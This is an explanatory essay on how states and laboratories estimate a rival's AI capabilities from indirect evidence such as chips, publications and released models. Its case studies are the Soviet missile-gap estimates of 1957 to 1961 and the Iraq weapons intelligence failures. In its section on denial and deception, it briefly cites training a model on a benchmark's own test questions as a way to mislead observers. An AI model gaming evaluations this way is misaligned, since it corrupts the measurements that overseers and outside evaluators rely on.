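# How States and Laboratories Estimate a Rival's AI Capabilities Without Direct Access

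## What is lost when direct monitoring ends, and what can still be seen

Estimating a rival's AI capabilities without direct access means working out what another country or company can do with artificial intelligence when outsiders are not allowed to inspect its laboratories, test its best systems or question its staff. Estimators use evidence such as chip purchases, buildings, published research, products on sale, official statements, and sometimes the fact that publication has stopped. States, chiefly the United States and China, make these estimates, as do AI laboratories and private research groups that use only public data. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet intelligence services had to assess missile forces they could not visit.

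### Direct monitoring and national technical means

Direct monitoring is observation at the source that the watched party permits or cannot prevent. For example, an inspector walks through a factory, a sealed camera records who enters a uranium store, or a tester runs a copy of the rival's software that its maker can no longer withdraw. National technical means are a state's own tools for collecting information remotely, such as satellites and listening posts, and do not require the other side to grant access.

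The second term comes from arms control treaties. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and each side checked the other with its national technical means. The agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede it. It exempted existing construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices, so a side that already assembled its weapons under a roof could continue.

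Treaties of this kind never defined national technical means. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) says the vagueness was intentional, because it left the parties flexibility about methods. Everyone understood that satellite pictures were a large part of it, but not all of it. The paper also distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of information, from verification, the political judgement of whether a party has complied and how much that matters. Rival states have no AI treaty with each other, so for now they can only monitor.

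When an agreement ends, an observer keeps its satellites but can lose both its inspectors and the other side's promise not to hide things from the satellites. States have never made each other such a promise about AI.

Private observers now do much of what only governments could once do. Ulrich and colleagues call this "public technical means", a phrase they take from the scientists Christopher Stubbs and Sidney Drell. Their example is the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an academic institute in California that published its discovery of a North Korean missile production site. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives unusual examples from the wide range of material on sale, such as recordings of shipyard sounds, which a government can use to judge the shipyards' health, and fish-finding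 sonar that picks up submarines. It also says that an inquiry can start with open sources, but that they cannot fully replace clandestine collection. Ulrich and colleagues worry more about quality, because small organisations often lack trained image analysts and wrong conclusions spread as fast as right ones.

### What counts as access to a rival's AI

No state has ever inspected a rival's AI laboratories, so "losing direct monitoring" in AI means losing some partial form of access. In the future, it could also mean the failure of an inspection agreement, but none exists yet.

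Compute is either the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models, or the total number of calculations that a job takes. Ten thousand chips running for a hundred days do as many calculations as a hundred thousand of the same chips running for ten days, but the larger group has ten times the capacity. Because chips differ in power, analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are public. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities with less work than the original took.

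| Form of access | What an outsider gets | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | A working copy to run, test and take apart | The developer keeps its next model closed |
| Paid access to a model | The model's answers to whatever the tester asks, but not its internals | The developer bars a country's customers, closes the tester's accounts, or keeps its best model off the market |
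| Outside evaluators | Test results, sometimes from before release | The developer ends the arrangement, or a government forbids the evaluators to share what they found |
| End-use checks on chips | An official's confirmation, on the spot, that exported chips are with the declared buyer | The host government refuses visits, or the buyer turns to middlemen or domestic chips |
| Open publication | Methods, model sizes and costs, as the developer reports them | The developer starts treating them as trade secrets, or a government classifies them |

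Some of these losses are worse than others. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testers can still measure the last open model and use it as a baseline for later estimates, though in AI a baseline becomes dated within months. (Nuclear inspectors also worry about losing continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material has been.) When paid access ends, only the results that testers saved remain. A developer would normally invite outside evaluators from its own country or a friendly one, so a rival state sees at most what they publish.

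Some of these forms of access also end for reasons other than secrecy. For example, a laboratory that bars foreign customers to stop distillation also shuts out foreign testers.

Even if nothing in the table were lost, an observer would see only the models that a developer chooses to show. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, in 2026 that some Chinese models are not public, so the true gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He offered no evidence about any particular hidden model, and "larger" is harder to defend than "smaller". Released models show the minimum that a country's laboratories can do, so unreleased Chinese models could only narrow the gap. The gap could be larger than it appears only if China's released models perform worse in practice than on tests, or if the United States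 is also holding back better models, which it may be.

### Owning, being able, using, intending

An estimate of a rival's AI may concern four different things:

- what the rival owns, such as chips, buildings and electricity supply;
- what its systems can do;
- what it has put into use, in its army or its economy;
- what it intends.

Evidence about a laboratory's computing power is often poor evidence about what its models can do. A count of chips gives a rough idea of how large a model the laboratory could train, but doesn't show whether its engineers trained it well. Distillation makes the count even less informative, because a laboratory with few chips can train on a stronger model's outputs and may get a better model than its own compute would have allowed.

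Judging how well a rival can use a model is at least as hard as judging what the model can do. The Cipher Brief's article argues that a lead of a few months in models is close to meaningless for a military, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official interviewed for the article, thinks that once models are "good enough" the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. Neither claim rests on measurement, and "close to meaningless" seems too strong for uses that need little integration, such as cyber operations. Still, test scores cannot settle who has the stronger military AI, because that also depends on how quickly and how well armed forces put the models to use.

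Intentions are a separate matter again. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which, according to the military scholars it quotes, President Kennedy's central problem was how far the Soviet Union would go. An exact count of the missiles on the island would not have told him. (It would still have been useful to anyone planning an air strike on them.)

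Official estimates tend to combine claims about a rival's ability with claims about its intentions. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its annual threat assessment. According to The Cipher Brief, the assessment calls Beijing "the most capable competitor in this field" and adds that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The claim about ability and the claim about intention need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

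There is reason to expect intelligence agencies in particular to infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examined which indicators governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It drew on more than 30,000 documents on three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the view of it in Reagan's second term, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Two established theories predict that observers will look at an adversary's costly actions, such as pulling out of a foreign war, or at changes in its armaments. The cases better fitted a third account, in which leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person, while intelligence organisations relied on the weapons inventories they had spent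 years learning to count.

Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not judge whether any of these observers were right, so her study is evidence of what observers pay attention to, not of how well each indicator works. Still, chips are the easiest thing in AI to count, and an agency that has built up a staff to count them will be tempted to infer Beijing's plans from the total.

### Signals, indices, and attempts to mislead

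In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory on the fact that some evidence is easier to fake than other evidence. He separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act meant to convey something to an observer, and the sender could produce it just as easily if it were false. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to the real capability or intention. Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is, and adds that scholars now mostly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals". Costly signals, such as the public pledges that CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends for AI policy, would harm a sender who did not mean them.

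A government's announcement that its new missile can fly 10,000 kilometres is a signal, because a government with a worse missile could announce the same thing. If a foreign radar then tracks a test flight over that distance, the flight is an index, since a missile without the range could not make it.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model that it trailed the best American systems by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. This acknowledgement too is a signal. A Chinese company might overstate the gap slightly if it feared tighter export controls, or understate it if it wanted customers, so the admission may not be candid even though companies seldom volunteer that they are behind. An index would be the score an outsider gets by running the downloaded model on questions its developers never saw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that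 tracks AI progress, puts the gap at closer to seven months.

Whether something counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of how the world works. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat riots in a rival's cities as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who doesn't believe this will ignore them. Similarly, chip purchases are an index of AI capability for someone who thinks that compute largely determines how good a model is, but a much weaker one for someone who thinks that clever methods or distillation can compensate for having less compute.

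Rivals also deliberately manipulate the evidence through denial and deception. Denial leaves an observer with less evidence by hiding what is true, as when a state puts a roof over a missile site or a laboratory removes the size of its training run from a paper. Deception shows the observer something false, such as a wooden missile left out for the satellites or a model trained on the questions of the test that will measure it. The observer then has at least as much evidence as before, but some of it is wrong, and the damage is greatest when deception corrupts something the observer had taken for an index. CSIS points to a milder version that needs no forgery, because there is now so much public data that someone can select from it to support nearly any story.

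Ordinary secrecy can look just like denial. The 1972 agreement exempted existing building practices for this reason, since a roof over an assembly yard might be there to block surveillance or just to keep out rain. Similarly, an AI company that stops publishing may be hiding a breakthrough from a foreign state, but it is probably more often hiding its methods from commercial competitors.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

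Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on all this. Its simplest form uses odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival laboratory has built a data centre of 100,000 H100e. The odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. A trade newspaper then reports that the laboratory has ordered a very large power connection. The analyst judges that such a report would have an 80% chance of appearing if the data centre existed and a 20% chance if it did not, so the report is four times as likely if the data centre exists. Multiplying the original odds by four gives 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/(12 + 7), or about 63%.

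A colleague who started at 10% and accepts the same ratio moves from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The two agree entirely about the newspaper report but still disagree about the data centre. Arguing further about the report will not help, so they would have to examine why one began at 30% and the other at 10%.

In these terms, signals and indices differ in their likelihood ratios. A statement that the rival would make whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A good index has a ratio far from 1, and deception works by moving that ratio back towards 1. If the analyst comes to think that the laboratory might plant such a story to impress investors, so that the report would have a 60% chance of appearing even without the data centre, the ratio falls from 4 to 4/3. The odds are then 4 to 7, and the probability is 36%, hardly more than before the report.

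Suppose a second newspaper then carries the story. If its editors copied it from the first, they would have printed it whether or not the data centre existed. Once the analyst has read the first report, the second therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 12 to 7. An analyst who misses the copying and multiplies by four again gets 48 to 7, or 87%. Doing the same with a third newspaper's copy gives 96%, although the copies add no evidence about the building. If the second newspaper had telephoned the contractor, its report would add some evidence, but less than a full factor of four if the contractor was also the first newspaper's source.

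Copying is easy to spot when two articles share their wording, but much harder when an official cites a think tank that relied on a newspaper that quoted another official. More people than ever comment on satellite images and trade data, and reports can multiply much faster than original observations.

People also fail to update when they should. Under Bayes' rule, contrary evidence always lowers confidence at least a little, but Yarhi-Milo argues that some decision-makers do not update at all, because the evidence is dull or does not fit their theory. CSIS gives the example of the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence had held a copy of the attack plan for at least a year, and an analyst reported that a Hamas exercise matched it. An Israeli unit responsible for challenging official assumptions issued four warnings, and Egypt's intelligence service issued another.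 On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated. Based on early analysis, CSIS attributes the failure to officers who had settled on a belief and interpreted each new piece of information to fit it.

The unit that issued the four warnings on that list was working from largely the same information as the analyst, so the warnings and the analyst's document were not five independent pieces of evidence. The Egyptian warning and the SIM cards appear to have come from elsewhere, and they deserved the most additional weight.

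## How the United States overestimated Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

In February 1960, the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers by mid-1961. It had four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history that compares the forecasts with the force later known to have existed. Americans feared a Soviet lead, which they called the missile gap. The government has since declassified the estimates, so anyone can now trace the assumptions behind them.

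### Sputnik and the figure of 500

The fear began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* quotes President Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that Eisenhower cared less about the satellite than about what it revealed of Soviet "capabilities for long-range missile attack". Sputnik was good evidence of how powerful Soviet rockets were, but it didn't show how many of them the Soviet Union had built as weapons.

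The agencies set out their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. In the 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which survives in a State Department edition, they judged that the Soviet Union could have 10 prototype ICBMs in 1959, 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They had detected four to six long-range tests and admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to indicate what Soviet industry could produce, not to forecast what it would produce.

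In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan traces the estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier estimate of bombers. Air Force analysts had expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, the analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

Some people who used the figure dropped the caveat about capacity. John Eisenhower, the president's son and an aide, kept it in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which said the Soviets "could have" 500 ICBMs in 1962, possibly in 1961. But strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, treated 500 as the expected number. According to Kaplan, they thought they were being more than cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or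 250 missiles. By then some agencies expected 50, but the RAND analysts had no way of knowing that.

### Boasts, a pause in testing, and few photographs

On 4 December 1958 a Soviet delegate told a conference in Geneva that ICBMs were "at present in mass production". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the same claim in February 1959. The CIA (1992) history of its U-2 spy plane calls these claims "sheer propaganda". Engineers were having trouble with the SS-6, the only Soviet ICBM at the time, and launched none from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959. In November 1959 Khrushchev told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not mention their range, and the Soviet Union really was building many medium-range missiles.

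When American monitors noticed the pause in testing, CIA analysts inferred that the Soviets had run into difficulties, while the Air Force inferred that the missile was ready. A pause was about equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it was little help in choosing between them. When testing resumed, that was slight evidence against the Air Force's view, though armed forces also test missiles they have already deployed.

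In August 1958 Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets had fired far more than the six long-range missiles the agency had counted. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Lanphier reasoned that a country that had fired only six could not be about to deploy hundreds, as forecast, so the count must be wrong. An interagency committee found nothing to support him and suspected that his sources were including medium-range tests, which the same American radar in Turkey could detect. Lanphier was right that the forecast and the test count were incompatible, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong, not the count.

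Photographs of launch sites would have been better evidence than any of this, but Eisenhower limited U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. He worried about the "terrible propaganda impact" if the Soviets brought down a plane, and he did not want to provoke them during a crisis over Berlin. On 9 July 1959, a U-2 flew over the Urals and the test range at Tyuratam, the first overflight of the Soviet Union in more than 16 months. Its photographs showed that the Soviets were expanding the range but did not settle whether they had deployed missiles elsewhere.

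### One factory or two

In August 1959 Dulles asked a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft to review the evidence. Parkinson and Potter report that the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 ICBM tests after its last meeting, in November 1958, but there had been only 15. The members concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. They thought the Soviets might deploy about ten missiles in the short term, and no more than 400 to 500 by late 1962.

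The agencies adopted this view of the pace in an estimate of November 1959, which did not forecast the size of the force. They did forecast it in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department reproduces and dates to 9 February 1960. For this they had to combine three kinds of reasoning:

- From the tests, they judged that about ten missiles had become operational around 1 January 1960.
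- From assumed Soviet goals, they worked out how large a force Moscow might want. Severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, would take 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. They doubted that Moscow would attempt this, because it would require a crash programme and American bombers and submarines could still retaliate. They therefore assumed that it wanted a smaller but still "substantial" force.
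- From assumed factory capacity, they worked out how fast that force could grow. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the range corresponded to the output of one plant, and the high end to two.

In that estimate, the total ICBM stock grows from 50 in mid-1960 to between 175 and 270 a year later, or roughly 10 to 18 missiles a month. Nobody had observed production at these rates. Even in August 1960, the agencies conceded in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had "no direct evidence" of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test ranges.

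The table gives the main line of each estimate in launchers, except the 1958 figures, which count missiles. The State Department's edition omits the yearly chart from the August 1960 estimate, so that row's mid-1961 figure comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 forecasts and the actual numbers are from Parkinson and Potter. Dashes mark years without a published figure.

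| Estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (capacity only) | 100 during the year | 500 at the earliest | 500 at the latest | — |
| February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (CIA director's view) | — | 150 | — | 400 |
| June 1961 | — | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | — | 10–25 (in September) | — | 75–125 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

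The forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, about seven to nine times too high for mid-1962, and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The error shrank because the Soviet Union did build a sizeable force, but later than the agencies expected and with a different missile from the SS-6. The SS-6 was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and burned a super-cooled fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. American analysts later judged that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and to press on with a smaller successor. The agencies' strongest evidence of coming deployment was the continued testing of the SS-6, but the same rocket also remained the main booster of the Soviet space programme.

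### What each agency assumed

The agencies disagreed most after February 1960. The table shows their estimates for mid-1961, when the true number was four. The September row gives strength at about that time.

| Estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 |
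| September 1961 | joined the majority | 10–25 | about 50 |

(Kaplan dates the Army and Navy's figure of 50 to February 1960, but the estimate of that month has both services at about 140.)

In February 1960, the Air Force's estimate of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was still within the common range. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, disagreed with his colleagues about later years, forecasting 640 launchers for mid-1963 against their 350 to 450. His forecast was higher because he had a different view of Soviet aims. His colleagues thought the Soviet Union would be satisfied with a force that could deter an attack or strike first in an emergency, while Walsh thought it wanted "decisive military superiority". He did not claim to know of extra factories, and his colleagues agreed that Soviet industry could produce the force he described.

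The CIA based its figure on the more modest goal and the steady pace of testing. The Army and Navy began with a low estimate, based on the output of one plant, and had cut it sharply by August 1960. The Army's intelligence chief saw no evidence that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than their test programme needed. He also argued that the repeated failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that the other agencies overestimated because they dismissed it as insufficient. This was the best argument in the dispute, but the resulting figure of 50 was still about twelve times too high.

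Each service also had a budget to defend. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funding. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because the Army and Navy seemed to have such an obvious motive for them. The head of Navy intelligence had also refused for years to accept that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The Navy's low estimate deserves less credit than the Army's reasoning, because someone who always guesses low will be right whenever the truth is low. Still, analysts who discounted both estimates because of the services' motives rejected the figures closest to the truth.

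### The search for launch sites

By early 1960 the question was whether anyone could find a deployed Soviet ICBM. The Air Force kept an extensive list of suspected sites, which it had not shared with the interagency missile committee. A working group obtained the list, examined about 95 places, and reported in April. It confirmed only Tyuratam, the already known test range. It rated no site "probable", four "possible", twelve "undetermined", and the rest doubtful or negative.

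Analysts believed the SS-6 was too large to move except by rail, which made its launch sites easier to search for. Dulles therefore proposed flying U-2s along the railway lines. A flight on 5 February 1960 found a new bomber but no missile sites. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the other services and the CIA doubted that they had deployed any.

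Air Force officers could reply that most of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. CIA analysts had a partial answer. From what American contractors told them about building missile bases, they estimated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Activity on that scale should have left traces even where no plane had flown.

The CIA then sent Francis Gary Powers to fly across the entire Soviet Union from south to north on 1 May 1960. His planned route included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM sites in the north. A Soviet missile shot him down near Sverdlovsk before he reached them, and the overflights ended. According to Parkinson and Potter, photographs of Yur'ya and of a new launch area at Tyuratam could have linked both to a second type of ICBM, which would have undermined the estimates' central assumption a year sooner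 than happened.

The United States had no new pictures of the Soviet interior for three and a half months, until a satellite from the secret CORONA programme returned the first usable film from orbit in August 1960. Bird and Bird write that the film contained more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and showed no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

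Coverage mattered so much because the agencies had to show that a large missile force did not exist. Suppose the Soviet Union had 150 launchers in nineteen complexes of up to eight, the size the agencies later assumed for sites under construction. Suppose also that the complexes were scattered evenly over the likely areas and that analysts recognised any site they photographed. If the pictures covered a tenth of those areas (a fraction chosen only for illustration), the probability of seeing no complexes would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, so finding none would be weak evidence against a large force. If the pictures covered half the areas, the probability would fall to 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

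Other evidence arrived in the same months. In October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam. Analysts slowly inferred this from the announced death of the commander of the Soviet missile forces, a surge in flights to the area, and a three-month halt in testing. Launches in early 1961 confirmed that the missile was a new, smaller ICBM, the SS-7. In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British. Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. His report could not have settled the question alone, but it agreed with the photographs and with the emergence of the new missile.

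The June 1961 estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. In a memorandum from that summer, published by the State Department, an official explained that this figure depended on the belief that the Soviets had been steadily deploying their first ICBM for several years, and was now probably too high. The agencies then identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs from June and July. They also learned that sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges, so their photo interpreters knew what to look for.

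On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their figure to 10 to 25 launchers. In this estimate, which the State Department reproduces as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of which had not been on earlier lists of suspects. Many other suspected areas had turned out to contain no complexes. Nearly all the large mistakes that the search corrected were false alarms.

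The new figure was still somewhat too high, but the actual number of launchers in mid-1963, 91, fell within the agencies' forecast of 75 to 125. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting 250.

### Whether the boasts fooled the analysts

Khrushchev could easily make his claims, and no outsider could check them. He had reason to make them whether he had many missiles or hardly any, so they deserved very little weight. Eisenhower saw this, and when a reporter asked him about similar boasts from the Soviet defence minister, he replied that the Soviets also claimed to have invented the aeroplane, the car and the telephone. Most Americans, including many people in the intelligence agencies, nevertheless believed the boasts. Real Soviet achievements in space made them more believable, as did the missile launches, which took place at least once a week by the autumn of 1959. The boasts also suited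 Americans who wanted larger military budgets or wanted to attack Eisenhower's record.

Analysts used the Soviet boasts as evidence. In June 1959 the two CIA officers who did most of the work on these forecasts accepted as fact that mass production of ICBMs had begun. In August 1960 the agencies still thought that production in quantity had probably started in early 1959, when Khrushchev had announced it, although they had no direct evidence of its rate. An annex to the June 1961 estimate lists "Pertinent Soviet Statements" among the evidence, along with test activity, production and suspected sites (CIA 1961).

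The forecasts stayed high mainly because of how the U.S. agencies reasoned about factories and Soviet goals. Deception by Khrushchev alone does not explain the timing. The figure of 500 missiles dates from 1957 and 1958, before he claimed mass production, and the forecasts were already falling in 1959 and 1960 while his claims continued.

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and the agencies' record on shorter-range missiles supports that judgment well. In February 1960 they forecast 250 Soviet medium-range launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with about 200 launch pads firmly identified in photographs, they estimated 250 to 300. For these missiles they had long series of test firings to work from, and they correctly assumed that the Soviets wanted the weapon in large numbers.

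The high end of the ICBM range was an understandable error, since the Soviet Union probably could have built that many. The low end is harder to defend because it did not allow for the possibility that Moscow had decided against deploying the SS-6 in quantity. In February 1960 the agencies disagreed over whether the Soviets were using one factory or two, and the range they published reflected that disagreement. By August the working group had reported, the Army had made its case, and nobody had found a launch site outside the test ranges, but the CIA's director still chose an estimate of 150 ICBMs for the following summer.

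## Estimates after inspectors lost access in Iraq and Iran

American agencies had no observers inside the Soviet Union during the missile gap, but United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and left a detailed and fairly accurate record. In 2002, American analysts produced an estimate that was much less accurate than that record. In Iran, inspectors lost sight of the enriched uranium in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has mostly declined to guess what has happened to it since.

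### What inspectors had established in Iraq by December 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with its chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. By 1998 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud-type missiles Iraq had imported. It had also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and the demolition of al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents. The IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make weapon-usable nuclear material in meaningful quantities.

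Iraq still could not show what had become of about 550 shells filled with mustard gas, or prove how much VX nerve agent and anthrax it had made. It said that it had secretly destroyed much of this material in 1991 and kept few records. Inspectors called such items "unaccounted for", meaning only that the quantities in the records did not match. Over the next four years, many officials took the term as evidence that the items still existed.

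The inspectors left in mid-December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002. While they were gone, American agencies depended on defectors, satellite images of factories that could serve civilian or military purposes, and records of what Iraq was trying to buy abroad.

In October 2002, after less than three weeks' work, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate that judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for the weapons. In autumn 2004 the group published its main report, usually named after its head, Charles Duelfer. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman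 explained why the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

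CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The alloy was strong enough, Iraq had specified finer tolerances than a rocket seemed to need, and President Saddam Hussein appeared to take a personal interest in the purchase. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket parts. Most agencies therefore treated the tubes as leading evidence that Iraq was enriching uranium again.

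The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, disagreed about the tubes. The tubes' walls were too thick for an efficient rotor, and their alloy and 81-millimetre diameter matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. But the department accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the argument about the tubes and the broader conclusion.

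The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. It judged that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The Robb–Silberman Commission added that the Army's analysts hadn't known that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and similar tolerances.

All the agencies had agreed that the tubes *could* become rotors. But that alone was weak evidence, because Iraq might have ordered the same tubes for rockets. Iraq's secrecy in buying them was also weak evidence, since UN rules barred it from importing such tubes for any purpose.

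### The mobile laboratories

The agencies also judged that Iraq had vehicle-mounted factories for making biological agents. They estimated that these factories could probably make as much agent in three to six months as Iraq had produced in total before the Gulf War.

Nearly all of this came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped build the mobile plants and described an accident at one that killed 12 people. The Germans did not let American officers question him but passed on accounts of their interviews, which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) turned into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

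The agencies cited a few other sources, but these added little. One came through an Iraqi exile group, and in May 2002 the DIA warned that he was a fabricator. Nobody attached the warning to his earlier report, so analysts kept using it. According to the commission, a German official told a senior CIA officer in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might also be making things up.

Satellite pictures also cast doubt on Curveball's account, because they showed a wall at one site where he said the trucks drove in and out. Some analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary, put up to deceive them.

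The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had owned or was developing mobile biological plants. It concluded that two trailers captured in 2003, which the CIA and DIA had publicly called biological plants, were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. It also learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the project. In 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story.

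### How the agencies filled the gap

The commission traced much of the failure to assumptions that predated this evidence. In 1991 inspectors discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had known about. In 1995, after years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq hid weapons programmes, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. But without inspectors, they got little new evidence that could contradict this assumption, and they began to treat it as a finding.

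The agencies also counted reports that shared a source as if they were separate, including a hundred that all came from one man, Curveball. The commission similarly criticized the daily intelligence briefs for the president and other senior officials, in which repeated alarming items made it seem that there were many sources when there were very few.

The chemical weapons judgement had the same fault, although no informant was behind it. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons. They inferred from its presence at depots that Iraq was moving such weapons, and from an apparent increase in this traffic in 2002 that Iraq was making more. These findings were not independent, because they all depended on the same guess about what the truck was for, and it also had innocent uses.

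The increase may not have been real, because the United States had begun to photograph the suspected sites more often. If trucks visit a depot at a constant rate and a satellite takes twice as many pictures, analysts will see about twice as many trucks.

When searches found nothing, analysts tended to attribute this to Iraqi concealment. Iraq's history justified some allowance for that, but if a truck at a depot is evidence of weapons, its absence must be at least slight evidence against them. Analysts who treat both as confirmation learn nothing from the photographs. In 1960, the Army's intelligence chief had made much the same point about Soviet launch sites. According to the commission, the agencies had in effect come to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

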